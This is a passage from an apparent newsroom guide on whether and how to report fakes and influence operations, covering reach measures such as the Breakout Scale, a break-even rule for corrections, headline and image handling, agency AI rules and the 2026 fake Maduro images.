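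Reports that explain how investigators identified an operation carry a different risk. ISD attributes accounts to the operation partly by their creation dates, stolen logos, AI-generated voiceovers, and oddities such as QR codes or puzzle pieces in the images. Publishing these signs helps moderators and newsrooms, but the operators can also read the list and remove the signs that are easiest to change. It may make sense for investigators to publish the signs that are hard to change, such as emails asking for a fact-check, and pass the others to platforms.

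### Stating how far an operation reached

Telling readers how many people a campaign reached is another way to deny its makers an unearned reputation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is a useful example. It describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose accounts the company had banned from ChatGPT. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses.

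The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, through a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for outside confirmation of the impact they claimed. In one case, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email about events on Ukrainian history. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

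OpenAI also reported the reach of each Iranian activity separately. The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators' social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. On the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's spread from 1 to 6, OpenAI gave the articles a 4, the comments a 2 and the Russian operation a 5. A single rating for the Iranian campaign would have either exaggerated the reach of the comments or understated that of the articles.

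Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. OpenAI says those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The company sees only operations that used its products and that it caught, so the comparison may not hold for others.

Measures of reach can also mislead if they count corrections. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found some of the Russian fakes spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Such responses are reasonable evidence of spread when fact-checkers noticed the fakes on their own. But a campaign like Operation Overload asks for fact-checks by email, so the responses partly reflect its requests. Estimates of such a campaign's reach should exclude the articles it solicited, or at least count them separately.

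Even a careful rating can benefit the people it describes. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as 5, and its operators could cite that in their next report to their superior. But a vague account of a sinister Russian network would flatter them more and leave readers unable to judge how much of the threat was real.

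## Deciding whether to report a fake

Suppose the reader who sent the bribery clip to the regional newspaper found it on Facebook and has no connection with its maker. The editors still have to decide whether to write about it. Most published advice is to check first how far the clip has spread, because a correction can only help people who have seen the fake or soon will.

### The tipping point

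During the French presidential election of 2017, First Draft, a non-profit that helped newsrooms deal with false content online, publicly debunked rumours through its CrossCheck project. Its staff began to worry that they were helping some rumours spread beyond small communities. After the election they mostly emailed their findings to newsrooms instead, and concentrated on stories that an algorithm predicted people would share widely. First Draft's *10 questions to ask before covering misinformation*, which grew out of this experience, urges journalists to define a "tipping point", the stage of spread at which reporting a fake should do more good than harm.

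Kwan (2019), in *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, gives two signs that a fake has spread enough to report. Either it has moved from the community where it began to another platform, or it has started to spread quickly on one platform. A false accusation shared five times is less newsworthy than one shared 5,000 times, however outrageous it is. Waiting too long also does harm, because by then the falsehood may be out of control.

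Beyond that, the two guides mostly offer questions for editors to discuss:

- Are our readers likely to have seen the fake already, and what will happen if we bring it to them?
- How much traffic is enough, and which measures of traffic can we trust?
- Do we care how many people have seen it, or who they are? A rumour with a small audience may matter if politicians and reporters are in it.
- How many of the accounts sharing it belong to real people?
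- If somebody is manufacturing attention for it, do we want to make the public vigilant or get platforms and governments to act?

Traffic is hard to interpret because people can fake it. After Jeffrey Epstein's death in 2019, conspiracy hashtags dominated Twitter's US trending list. Kwan asks whether such a hijacked trend makes a debunk more urgent or less, but does not answer the question. Even a manufactured trend can spread a rumour widely, because the trending list shows it to many people.

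According to a stricter guide hosted by the Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, most disinformation does not merit professional coverage, and reporters should wait until it is clear that a large audience will take in the message.

Factors other than spread also matter. Phillips's 2018 advice, as the journalist Mathew Ingram summarises it, includes asking whether the story has some wider social benefit, such as adding to a discussion of solutions. The American Press Institute's list of considerations includes who created the falsehood and whether it has already had a demonstrable effect.

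The *Washington Post* weighed several such factors in May 2019, when someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to make her seem drunk. The clip had more than a million views before the paper wrote about it. Pelosi was second in line to the presidency, and the platforms' responses were also newsworthy because YouTube had removed the video and Facebook had refused to. The paper's business editor, David Cho, said there was no set formula for such decisions. The American Press Institute expects news organisations to reach the tipping point for reporting a fake at different times, because their audiences differ in size, location and make-up.

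### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of influence operations have a more formal test, Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale. Nimmo, who has studied these operations since 2014, explains it in a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The scale is based on how many communities have seen an operation's content and how many platforms it is on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include traditional media and celebrities' public statements.

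| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content is on one platform and stays in one community | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| 2 | It is on several platforms but never leaves its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 sites and forums, mostly to no response |
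| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before mainstream outlets reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Politicians or other celebrities repeat it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
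| 6 | It affects policy, diplomacy or events offline, or poses a credible risk of doing so | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation had staged |

An operation moves up a category when its content reaches a new kind of audience. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if only those followers see its posts. Nimmo ranks celebrities above news outlets because a politician's remark usually sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can reach people who never follow the news.

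Operations can also skip categories. Weeks before the 2019 British general election, Secondary Infektion went straight from Category Two to Five when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, unveiled trade documents it had planted online. The mayoral clip, with a few hundred views on Facebook, is in Category One. It would move to Five if the candidate's opponent mentioned it in a debate, and to Six if the council suspended her because of it.

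Nimmo says investigators may do best to keep watching an operation in Category One or Two until they are confident who is behind it. He suggests telling the platforms about a Category Three operation first and the public later, because news coverage could push it into Category Four. An operation already in Category Five or Six is more likely to merit immediate exposure. Researchers who publish should also state the category, so that they do not accidentally push the operation into a higher one.

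The categories measure potential impact. People must see a message before it can persuade them, but Nimmo does not claim that they believed what they saw. The category also does not show the size of the audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three, although its typical social media posts got few views and its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

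A single rating for a long campaign can mislead as well. Nimmo compares two videos from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation. Only a cluster of automated accounts shared the first, but Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted the second to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo would describe the campaign as a steady Two with occasional jumps to Five.

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most of the operations OpenAI tracks rate a 1 or a 2. The company still publishes reports on some of them. *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a 1 to a set of accounts probably run from China, because their comments and cartoons stayed on X and drew almost no engagement. OpenAI had already banned the accounts from ChatGPT, so it had less to gain from watching quietly. Despite the low reach, it was also concerned that a related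 network had targeted OpenAI, a private company in an industry that matters to the Chinese government.

The scale doesn't measure whether a fake has reached people in a newspaper's region, which is important in deciding whether to report it. A Venezuelan minister's retweet puts a video in Category Five even if no one in that region has seen it.

### A break-even rule

Simple arithmetic shows what share of readers must already have seen a fake for a correction to reduce overall belief in it. The calculation uses round numbers for illustration and covers only what readers believe.

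Let q be the share of a story's readers who have already seen the fake. The story lowers their belief by d points, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone else hears the claim for the first time and ends up with r points of new belief. The average change per reader is:

(1 − q) × r − q × d

Coverage reduces belief overall when this is negative, which happens when:

q > r ÷ (r + d)

| Reduction for people who had seen it (d) | New belief among newcomers (r) | Share who must have seen it |
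|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | Any share above zero |

The first row is close to what experiments found immediately after people read a clear text correction. The second describes a weaker correction from a source that many readers distrust. The third combines the smallest benefit measured a week later with the largest plausible harm to newcomers. If the newspaper shows the clip with a warning, newcomers' belief in the fake may rise by 15 points or more, and the first row's threshold rises from 9% to 43%.

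As r approaches zero, so does the threshold. In most experiments on text corrections, r could not be distinguished from zero. If r is zero, coverage reduces belief overall even when only one reader has seen the fake. An editor who wants to stay silent then needs a reason other than the fear that readers will believe the fake.

There are several such reasons. The story may send readers to search for the clip, teach the forger's method, or give the forger the publicity he wanted. It can also harm the person depicted even when nobody believes the fake, most obviously when the fake is sexual, because the humiliation comes from people seeing or hearing about it. If an editor could express these harms as c points per reader, the threshold would be (r + c) ÷ (r + d). With r at zero, d at 20 and c at 1, it is 5%. Nobody has measured c, and it varies widely from one fake to another, but an editor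 who chooses silence when r is zero is assuming that c exceeds qd.

Suppose 400 people have seen the mayoral clip, all of them among the newspaper's 200,000 readers. Then q is 0.2%, far below any of the thresholds that assume newcomers gain some belief. If r is 2 and d is 20, newcomers gain a total of 399,200 points of belief and earlier viewers lose 8,000. The story would reduce belief overall only if r were below about 0.04, and no experiment so far has been precise enough to detect an effect that small.

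The editors therefore cannot know whether the story would slightly raise or slightly lower belief overall. Any benefit would be small, since the 8,000 points are equivalent to 80 people going from complete certainty to complete disbelief. The story would also give 199,600 people a phrase to search for and attach a bribery allegation to the candidate's name. The newspaper should hold the story unless the clip is about to spread.

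If the same clip has three million views, the newspaper first has to work out how many came from its own readers, since many views come from other regions or from people watching twice. If half of its readers have seen the clip, coverage lowers belief by an average of 9 points per reader using the figures in the first row of the table, and by 2.5 points using those in the second. Coverage also adds less through search and reward because the fake has already reached so many people, so the newspaper should publish.

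A very large view count can still mean a small q. The US has about 260 million adults, so the Pelosi video's first million views came from fewer than 0.4% of them, even if nobody watched it twice. Reaching 9% of a nationally representative audience would take more than 23 million viewers. The *Washington Post*'s readers follow politics closely and were presumably much more likely than other Americans to have seen or heard about the video. A national broadcaster would have introduced the video to nearly all of its viewers, so it would have needed a reason to cover it, such as Facebook's refusal to act.

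The newspaper should also count people who will soon see the fake. If the mayoral clip's audience of 400 doubles every 12 hours, it will reach 409,600 in five days. Few posts keep spreading at that rate, but the possibility is why Kwan treats speed as a sign of the tipping point.

### Objections to silence

One objection to staying silent is that it works only if rival outlets do the same. A newspaper that holds the mayoral story gains little if the local radio station runs it the next morning. Competing outlets sometimes cooperate. After the Christchurch attacks, some of New Zealand's major media organisations pledged to limit coverage of statements championing white supremacist or terrorist ideology, as far as open justice allowed. But restraint was imperfect even where a court had ordered it. According to Nieman Reports, some outlets blurred the suspect's face in court images, as required,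 but also published other images that showed it.

Restraint by one outlet still has some value, because each outlet that reports the fake adds newcomers of its own. When a rival publishes, the editors should estimate q again. If the radio station's report reaches 60,000 of the newspaper's readers, q rises from almost nothing to 30%, above the first threshold and just short of the second. If the station presented the clip as genuine, the newspaper has a strong case for publishing a correction. If the station debunked it well, those readers already have most of the benefit of a correction, and a second story would mainly reach newcomers.

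Staying silent can also seem paternalistic, since editors are deciding that readers are better off not knowing something. But editors leave out most of what they learn, usually for lesser reasons. The American Press Institute says an editor might legitimately decide not to publicise a local meeting of anti-vaccination campaigners if there is no compelling reason to cover it. It also cautions that choosing not to cover something can be as much of a statement as covering it, and that journalists must be able to defend the decision. A newsroom can defend its decisions more easily if it publishes its criteria and answers anyone who asks about a particular clip. The retired teacher, for example, has already seen the video, so telling her it is fake does not expose her to it.

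The third objection is that the makers of fakes go on posting when others stay silent, so anyone who looks for information finds only their version. Social Media, Ethics, and Automation's *Responding to trolls?* summarises an essay for The Verge in which the writer Film Crit Hulk argued that "don't feed the trolls" does not stop harassment, because harassers who get no reaction keep pushing until they get one. George Lincoln Rockwell reacted to quarantine in much the same way. A writer for Salon (2026) applies the point to coverage of influencers in the "manosphere", a set of online communities for men that the writer links to misogyny and radicalisation. The writer argues that silence about such people is not neutral and that journalists should change how they cover them.

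This objection is strong when the maker has a specific target. Ignoring a schoolboy who makes fake images of a classmate does not help her, and the school and the police have to act whether or not a newspaper writes about it. The objection is weaker when the maker mainly wants press coverage. If newsrooms ignore him, he may keep posting, but he won't get that coverage.

Phillips, whose interviews with journalists did much to popularise restraint, argues in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024) that news coverage no longer shapes public discussion as it did a few years earlier, because millions of people get their information from platforms such as TikTok. She adds that some outlets learned the lessons of amplification "a little too well". They stopped reporting many of Donald Trump's most outrageous falsehoods, especially those he posted on his own network, Truth Social. The claims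 kept circulating among his supporters, while many other people no longer knew what he was saying.

Her essay includes no measurements, and she notes that she wrote it before the upheavals of summer 2024 made American political news hard to avoid. The first argument also doesn't clearly favour publication. If fewer people follow the news, a newspaper protects fewer people from a fake by staying silent, but its stories also spread the fake to fewer people and correct fewer false beliefs, so each decision has lower stakes. Platform figures are also a worse guide when audiences are divided, since a clip that most TikTok users have seen may be new to nearly everyone who reads a regional newspaper.

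Her second argument is more persuasive. In 2019 David Lauter, Washington bureau chief of the *Los Angeles Times*, told the American Press Institute that ignoring some of Trump's statements let journalists cover matters more pressing for their readers. Phillips describes the drawback of that habit. The public loses little by not hearing about a fake from an anonymous account, but voters need to know when a president or candidate posts one, whether or not they believe it. The break-even rule leaves this out because it counts only belief in the fake, not what readers learn about the person who shared it.

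Phillips also observes that the same coverage can help with one audience and do harm with another. She thinks the findings of the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 had to be publicised, but they also fed a right-wing story that the convicted rioters were "hostages". The values of r and d therefore average over groups that may respond in opposite ways. Phillips admits that she has no solution, but an editor can at least ask whether the readers who distrust the newspaper are also the ones who have seen the fake. If they are, a correction from a source they trust more would do more good.

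### Between silence and a full story

The newspaper can get the forensic analysis and the candidate's response, write the debunk, and hold it until a trigger agreed in advance is met. Reasonable triggers include the clip reaching real users on a second platform, a politician or well-known account sharing it, or several readers asking about it in one day. The only fake in ISD's Operation Overload sample that spread widely did so after a famous account shared it. A newsroom with a debunk ready could have responded within hours, when corrections work best.

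Preparation has worked before. Investigators were able to expose Secondary Infektion's part in the British election leak because others had recorded the operation's distinctive features while it was still failing to attract attention. But waiting takes staff time, which is wasted if the fake never spreads. Waiting also fails if a pre-election media blackout begins before the trigger comes, so editors in countries with blackouts have to make their final decision earlier.

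A second option is to warn only the people who are likely to have seen the fake. First Draft raised the idea of sending direct messages to accounts that had engaged with a falsehood, and of buying Facebook advertisements aimed at particular groups. If 400 of the 2,000 members of a local Facebook group have seen the mayoral clip, a warning posted there has a q of 20%, 100 times the q of a story to all the newspaper's readers. The warning reduces belief under the first set of figures but still does not under the second.

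First Draft asked whether news organisations should warn people directly at all. A message from a newspaper to someone who shared a post could feel like surveillance. The group's moderators or the candidate's own campaign may be better placed to post the warning, though members can still copy it to people who have never heard of the clip. For a scam, a bank or a school can often reach exactly the people the scammers are targeting.

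The newspaper could also publish its debunk online without promoting it on the front page, in alerts or on social media. Nearly everyone who finds the page by searching for the candidate's name and "bribe video" has already heard of the clip, so q is close to 100%. The page also fills a gap in the search results that the forger's content would otherwise fill. The newspaper cannot fully control who else sees the page, since another outlet may pick up the story or a recommendation feed may show it to people who weren't searching for it.

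Finally, the editors can report the pattern without the example. They might write that forgers are using cloned voices to invent confessions by local politicians, explain how to check such a recording, and mention neither the clip nor the candidate. This prepares readers for the next fake without giving the forger publicity for this one. But general warnings can also make people doubt genuine recordings, so the editors need to explain how rare such fakes are and how a newsroom confirms that a recording is real. In a race with only two candidates, readers may guess whom the article is about. The article also won't tell the 400 people who have already watched the clip that it is fake, or clear the candidate they may think took a bribe.

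## Showing, describing and linking to a fake

Suppose the candidate's opponent mentions the bribery clip in a televised debate, and the regional newspaper decides to publish the debunk it has prepared. The editors can still limit how much the story amplifies the clip. Online, people often see one part of a story without the rest. A phone alert shows only the headline, and anyone can copy the picture and post it alone. Each part therefore has to be accurate and clear for someone who sees nothing else.

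### The headline

PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, reminds journalists that readers may share an article before they read it. If the headline is "Candidate admits taking bribe in viral video", those readers pass on the accusation even if the article refutes it, and the newspaper's name can make it seem more credible.

In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that headlines asking whether a person was involved in wrongdoing made readers think worse of that person. Headlines denying the involvement also did some damage, though less. "Did candidate take bribe?" is therefore a poor headline, and "Candidate did not take bribe" is only somewhat better.

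Headlines can instead state what is true. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* compared corrections that affirmed a fact with corrections that rejected a myth. Affirming the fact changed beliefs more durably over one week, particularly among older adults, but the advantage was gone by three weeks. The study tested whole corrections, so it only indirectly supports Kwan's advice to lead with the truth where possible and keep the accusation out of the headline.

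If the newspaper leaves out the accusation, people who search for the candidate's name and "bribe video" may not find the correction. The newspaper can use those words in the article, where search engines will still index them.

### The opening sentence

Journalism trainers often recommend the "truth sandwich", which the linguist George Lakoff popularised. The writer states the fact, then the falsehood, then the fact again. For the mayoral clip, a reporter could say that the candidate was discussing bus fares, that someone altered the footage to make her confess to a bribe, and that the original recording contains no such confession.

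Psychologists tested whether this order matters in two experiments with 1,046 people in total. Participants rated false claims about cancer. Some then read a truth sandwich, some read a correction that began with the falsehood, and a control group read no correction. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich had no advantage either immediately or two weeks later. An earlier series of experiments also found that the format made little difference. The clearest sign of a difference came from one experiment, in which corrections that began with the myth worked better after a delay than those that began with the fact.

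The sandwich is still useful despite these results. The participants had a complete correction to read, while people online often see only the first few words in a search result or preview. Putting the fact first protects those readers, and the experiments suggest that it does little harm to people who read the whole correction.

Explanation matters more than order. In *The Role of Familiarity*, more detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer. The explanation should say how the newspaper knows the clip is false, for example by describing the original interview. Details of how the forger cloned the voice mainly help other forgers.

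### Images and clips

Showing the fake carries the largest risk of influencing what people believe, since Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfakes influenced many viewers who knew the videos were fake. Kwan suggests using selected stills or short excerpts instead of embedding the original. A still from the bribery clip leaves out the spoken confession, so it should do less harm, although the deepfake experiments did not test this. But if the fake is a photograph, a still reproduces the whole deception.

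An editor has several options short of a playable clip:

- *Description*: the reporter says in words what the fake depicts. For sexual material this is the only option.
- *Cropped detail*: the newspaper shows only the part that gives the fake away, such as a badge that belongs to no real unit.
- *Comparison*: the altered frame appears beside the genuine one, as in the *Washington Post*'s treatment of the slowed-down Pelosi video.
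- *Labelled still*: the whole frame appears with a warning written across it.

Showing a fake beside the original works well when someone has altered real footage, but a wholly synthetic image may have no original. Blurring hides a face or a distressing detail but may also lead curious readers to look for the clear version.

Kwan recommends large text and bright colours over the manipulated image, because people scroll quickly. PEN America asks journalists to watermark any part of a fake that they show and to explain how it was manipulated. The label should be part of the image file. If the website adds it only as a caption or a separate layer, anyone who saves the picture gets an unlabelled copy. In a video, the label has to stay on screen throughout, or someone can extract an unlabelled clip.

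Where the label goes also matters. Visible AI watermarks are often easy to remove or crop out (Euronews, 2026), and so is a newsroom's label in the corner of a picture. Text across the middle is harder to remove cleanly, though a determined person with editing software can still do it.

The harm a copy does after losing its label depends on how widely the fake has already spread. If millions of people have shared an image, nobody gains anything by removing the label from a newspaper's copy. But if a clip is obscure, or its platform has deleted it, the newspaper's copy may be the best one available. Editors should then publish a small, low-resolution crop or describe the clip in words.

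### Links

A link to a live post sends the maker new viewers, and on some platforms views earn money. It also puts readers one click from the account's other material and from whatever the platform recommends next. An embedded post has the same problems and also displays the fake inside the article. In 2019, Joan Donovan told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters should avoid embedding or linking to known online spaces of radicalisation. Some outlets had linked to the Christchurch gunman's writings.

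Fact-checkers have to let readers check their work, so many link to archived copies. AFP's *How we work* explains that its fact-checkers do this to avoid adding clicks to the original post. An archived page also preserves the evidence if the poster deletes or edits the original. Lead Stories' *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026) gives two archived copies of the post it examines and includes a screenshot.

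An archive link removes much of the reward but only some of the reach, because the copy still displays the fake without the newspaper's label. The copy can also remain available after a platform has removed the original. A newspaper writing for the general public can usually give the platform, the date and a description, and share the archived copy only with people who have a good reason to see it. A specialist fact-checking site has more reason to link, since its readers may want to examine the evidence.

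### The social media post

When a newsroom shares an article, the platform usually displays a headline and one picture. If the website automatically chooses the first image in the story, that picture may be the unlabelled fake, and followers who scroll past will see it under the newsroom's name without the correction. An editor should choose the preview picture by hand and check the result before posting. An ordinary photograph of a candidate is also a poor choice if the headline beside it mentions a bribe.

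Quoting or replying to the original post adds engagement, which may lead platforms to show it to more people. A labelled screenshot avoids this. *As AI images flood the internet*, a guide from the journalism training project Trusting News, advises newsrooms to explain their checks wherever a picture appears, including in captions, newsletters and social posts. If there is no room, they can link to a fuller explanation.

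### Updates and corrections

PEN America advises reporters covering breaking news to put only checked facts in live updates and to avoid hinting at what they have not confirmed. An update such as "We are looking into a video of the candidate" goes against this advice because it prompts people to look for the video before the newspaper can tell them anything about it.

Reporters sometimes mistake a real recording for a fake, or a fake for a real one. Reuters' *Standards & Values* commits the agency to correcting errors "promptly, clearly and comprehensively", in captions and graphics as well as stories. Editors also have to change the headline that search engines display, and sometimes the web address, which often keeps the original headline's words. Social posts need a separate correction because people who saw the mistake there may never return to the article.

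Old fakes also come back. In March 2026, an AI-generated image of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president whom US forces had captured that January, reappeared, presented as a genuine picture of him in solitary confinement. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026) names at least six Taiwanese outlets that used it, two months after fact-checkers had exposed it. Labels on the debunks could not prevent this because unlabelled originals were still circulating. If a debunk stays online with the date and a clear description of the image, picture editors can at least find it when they check the image.

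### What three news agencies' rules allow

News agencies supply pictures to thousands of other newsrooms, so their decisions about fakes reach far beyond their own websites.

| Agency | Rule in its own words | Consequence for a story about a fake |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Staff will not send out AI images "suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality" | Staff normally describe a deceptive image without supplying it |
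| AFP | "We cannot use evidence from an AI-detection tool on its own" | A fact-checker needs other evidence, such as a reverse image search |
| Reuters | "Do not alter still images or video footage beyond the methods normally used" | Staff cannot create a misleading picture, but the rule does not address showing someone else's |

The Associated Press (AP) has the most direct rule. *Standards around generative AI* (Barrett) makes an exception for an AI-generated "illustration or work of art" that is the subject of a story and is clearly labeled in the caption. It is unclear whether a forged news photograph counts as an illustration. Fortune (2023) described the exception more broadly, as covering any altered material that is the subject of a story. AP expanded the AI chapter of its Stylebook in May 2026 (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

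A caption also offers less protection than a label on the picture, because people can copy the image without it. AP's and Reuters' bans on altering pictures seem to conflict with the advice to write a warning on fakes. But the bans exist to stop journalists deceiving readers, and a warning across a fake helps prevent deception. Still, an agency should settle in writing whether it allows such warnings before a picture editor has to decide under deadline.

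Reuters' other guidance is mainly about its own use of AI. In a 2023 staff memo published by Talking Biz News, the agency made its reporters and editors responsible for approving any content that relies on AI. A newsroom writing its own policy needs both AFP's rule, which is the most useful for deciding whether something is fake, and AP's, which is the most useful for deciding whether to distribute it.

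### The images of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 Donald Trump announced that US forces had seized Maduro, and supposed photographs of him in custody appeared online before any official one. One showed two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents leading him away from an aircraft, and another showed him handcuffed in white clothes inside a military plane. A columnist in the Butler Eagle (2026) reported that NewsGuard had found seven false or misleading images and videos of the operation, with more than 14.1 million views on X in under two days. SEE Check's *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro’s Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets* found that news sites also used the pictures.

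*The New York Times* held both pictures back, and its director of photography, Meaghan Looram, explained why in a column the next day. According to CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026), the paper's analysts were suspicious of an aircraft with two rows of windows, which matched no plane they knew. Maduro's clothes also differed between the two pictures. The team used an AI detector as well as its own judgement, Trusting News reports.

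Trump then posted a photograph of Maduro blindfolded and handcuffed aboard an American warship. The *Times* could not fully verify this one either. It was cropped and of poor quality, and may have been a photograph of a printout or a screen. "Currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images," Looram wrote. The paper published the photograph anyway, with caveats, because the president's decision to post it was news whether or not the picture was genuine.

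The decision was reasonable but carried a risk. The photograph is by all accounts authentic, but experiments on deepfake warnings suggest that if it had been fake, the caveats would have removed only part of its influence. AP's guidance tells journalists not to use material if they have "any doubt at all" about its authenticity, and a strict reading would have kept Trump's photograph out of the paper. Readers would then have missed something they needed to know about their president, though a reporter could have described the picture.

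The *Times* did show the two suspect pictures on 4 January, in a column explaining why it had doubted them. By then millions of people had seen them, so the column added little to their reach. Looram was also candid about what the paper did not know. But a column published a day later reaches fewer people than the photograph did, so the original caption should have included the same explanation in a sentence or two.

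Other journalists were faster. In *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid*, EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, describes exposing a viral image hours before the official photograph appeared. It used SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in the output of its AI tools. The writer also warns that the first photo of a major breaking story is now more likely to be fake than real, but gives no figures to support this. Readers who believe the warning will have good reason to reject genuine pictures.

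### Wording uncertainty when the tools disagree

Tools that look for AI-generated images often disagree because they detect different things. A watermark detector looks for a signal that a particular company's generator added, while other detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation and estimate how likely the image is to be AI-generated. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but not finding one means little, because the image may come from another company's generator or have lost its watermark. EBU Spotlight reports that heavy filters and photographing a screen can defeat SynthID, and recommends testing cleaner copies.

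When two detection tools disagree about an image, a calculation can show how to interpret the result. Suppose Tool A flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures, Tool B flags 70% of fakes and 10% of genuine pictures, and only Tool A flags the image. The probability of this result is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for a fake and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a genuine picture, so the result is six times as likely if the image is fake.

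If the editors initially thought the image equally likely to be real or fake, the probability that it is fake rises to 86%. If they had good reason to start at 10%, it rises to 40%. Both figures assume that the tools err independently, which is doubtful if they were trained on similar images. The error rates for a blurry copy from a messaging app may also be unknown. A newspaper should not print such a percentage, but the calculation shows why evidence about where a picture came from matters as much as another tool.

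Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) recommends using tools as one part of a longer process. It distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which establishes whether it depicts what someone claims. A genuine photograph with a false caption can be authenticated but would still fail verification, so reporters should say which of the two they have done.

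| What the newsroom has established | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A detector found a generator's watermark, and other evidence agrees | "This image is AI-generated", followed by the evidence |
| The tools disagree, but details conflict with verified footage | "This image appears to be AI-generated", followed by the conflicts |
| The tools disagree, and reporters cannot find an original source | "We could not trace this image to any official source" |
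| The only evidence is a denial from the person depicted | "She says the recording is fake. We have not established whether it is" |

The wording in the third row follows Lead Stories, which in its headline about one Maduro picture claimed only what its reporter had found. Full Fact handled mixed evidence on another Maduro image well, letting readers see how much of the conclusion depends on each piece. It explained that editing can damage a SynthID watermark, then added that an account had said it made the picture with AI, that a forensics specialist saw odd reflections and textures, and that real footage looked significantly different.

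Newsrooms can just as easily be too confident that an image is fake. In August 2026 Maduro's official accounts posted two photographs of him in a New York prison. Newsroom Panama's *Official Accounts of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro, Publish Alleged Never-Before-Seen Images* (2026) had "The Three Mistakes that Gave him Away" in its headline, although according to its summary, experts and verification sites had only questioned the pictures. Days later Maduro's son said that prison staff had taken the photographs and that the family had received prints by post, according to an AFP report in El Universal's *¿Quién tomó las fotos de Maduro en prisión?* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but a photograph of a print can easily look strange. The headline "Experts question prison photos posted by Maduro's accounts" would have needed no correction whether the photos proved real or fake.

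### Rewriting a headline and opening

Suppose the candidate is called Ruth Calder and the newspaper is the *Courier*. A careless version of the story might begin like this:

> **Did Ruth Calder take a bribe? Watch the shocking deepfake that could sink her campaign**
>
> A bombshell video of mayoral candidate Ruth Calder admitting she took £20,000 from a developer is sweeping Facebook. Calder insists it is fake, and an online tool rated it "possibly AI". The maker probably copied her voice from a podcast with a free cloning app. See the full clip here.

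A better version uses the newspaper's own evidence:

> **Altered video of Ruth Calder replaces her words with an AI voice, original footage shows**
>
> Mayoral candidate Ruth Calder was talking about bus fares when the *Courier* filmed her in March. Someone has since used AI to alter the interview so that she appears to admit taking a bribe. The *Courier*'s original recording, which readers can watch in full, contains no such admission, and the *Courier* has found no evidence that she took a bribe. The altered clip had about 40,000 views on Facebook by Tuesday.

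| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The headline states what happened to the video instead of asking about a bribe | People who read only the headline do not come away with the accusation |
| The opening gives the fact, then the falsehood, then the fact | A short preview begins with something true |
| The original recording replaces her denial and the tool's rating | Readers do not have to trust a politician or an unreliable detector |
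| The story adds that there is no evidence of a bribe | Proving a video fake does not clear the person in it |
| "Bombshell", "sweeping" and "sink her campaign" become a view count | The maker gets no exaggerated claim of impact |
| The sum of money, the podcast and the cloning app disappear | The lie has fewer memorable details, and readers learn no method |
| A link to the genuine interview replaces the link to the fake | Curious readers have something true to watch |

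If Facebook's figures don't show how many of those views were local, the reporter should say so further down the story. The *Courier* should also recheck the count before anyone reposts the article, because a figure from Tuesday may be badly out of date by the weekend.

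## Protecting the people depicted in fakes

Suppose the forger had made a sexual image of Ruth Calder instead of a bribery confession. Even if the *Courier* showed within an hour that the image was fake, and every reader believed the paper, she would still have been humiliated. A sexual deepfake hurts the person in it because people see it, search for it and talk about it, whether or not it fools them. People who use deepfakes to harass journalists aim to humiliate them, not to deceive anyone, according to *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026), a guide from Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

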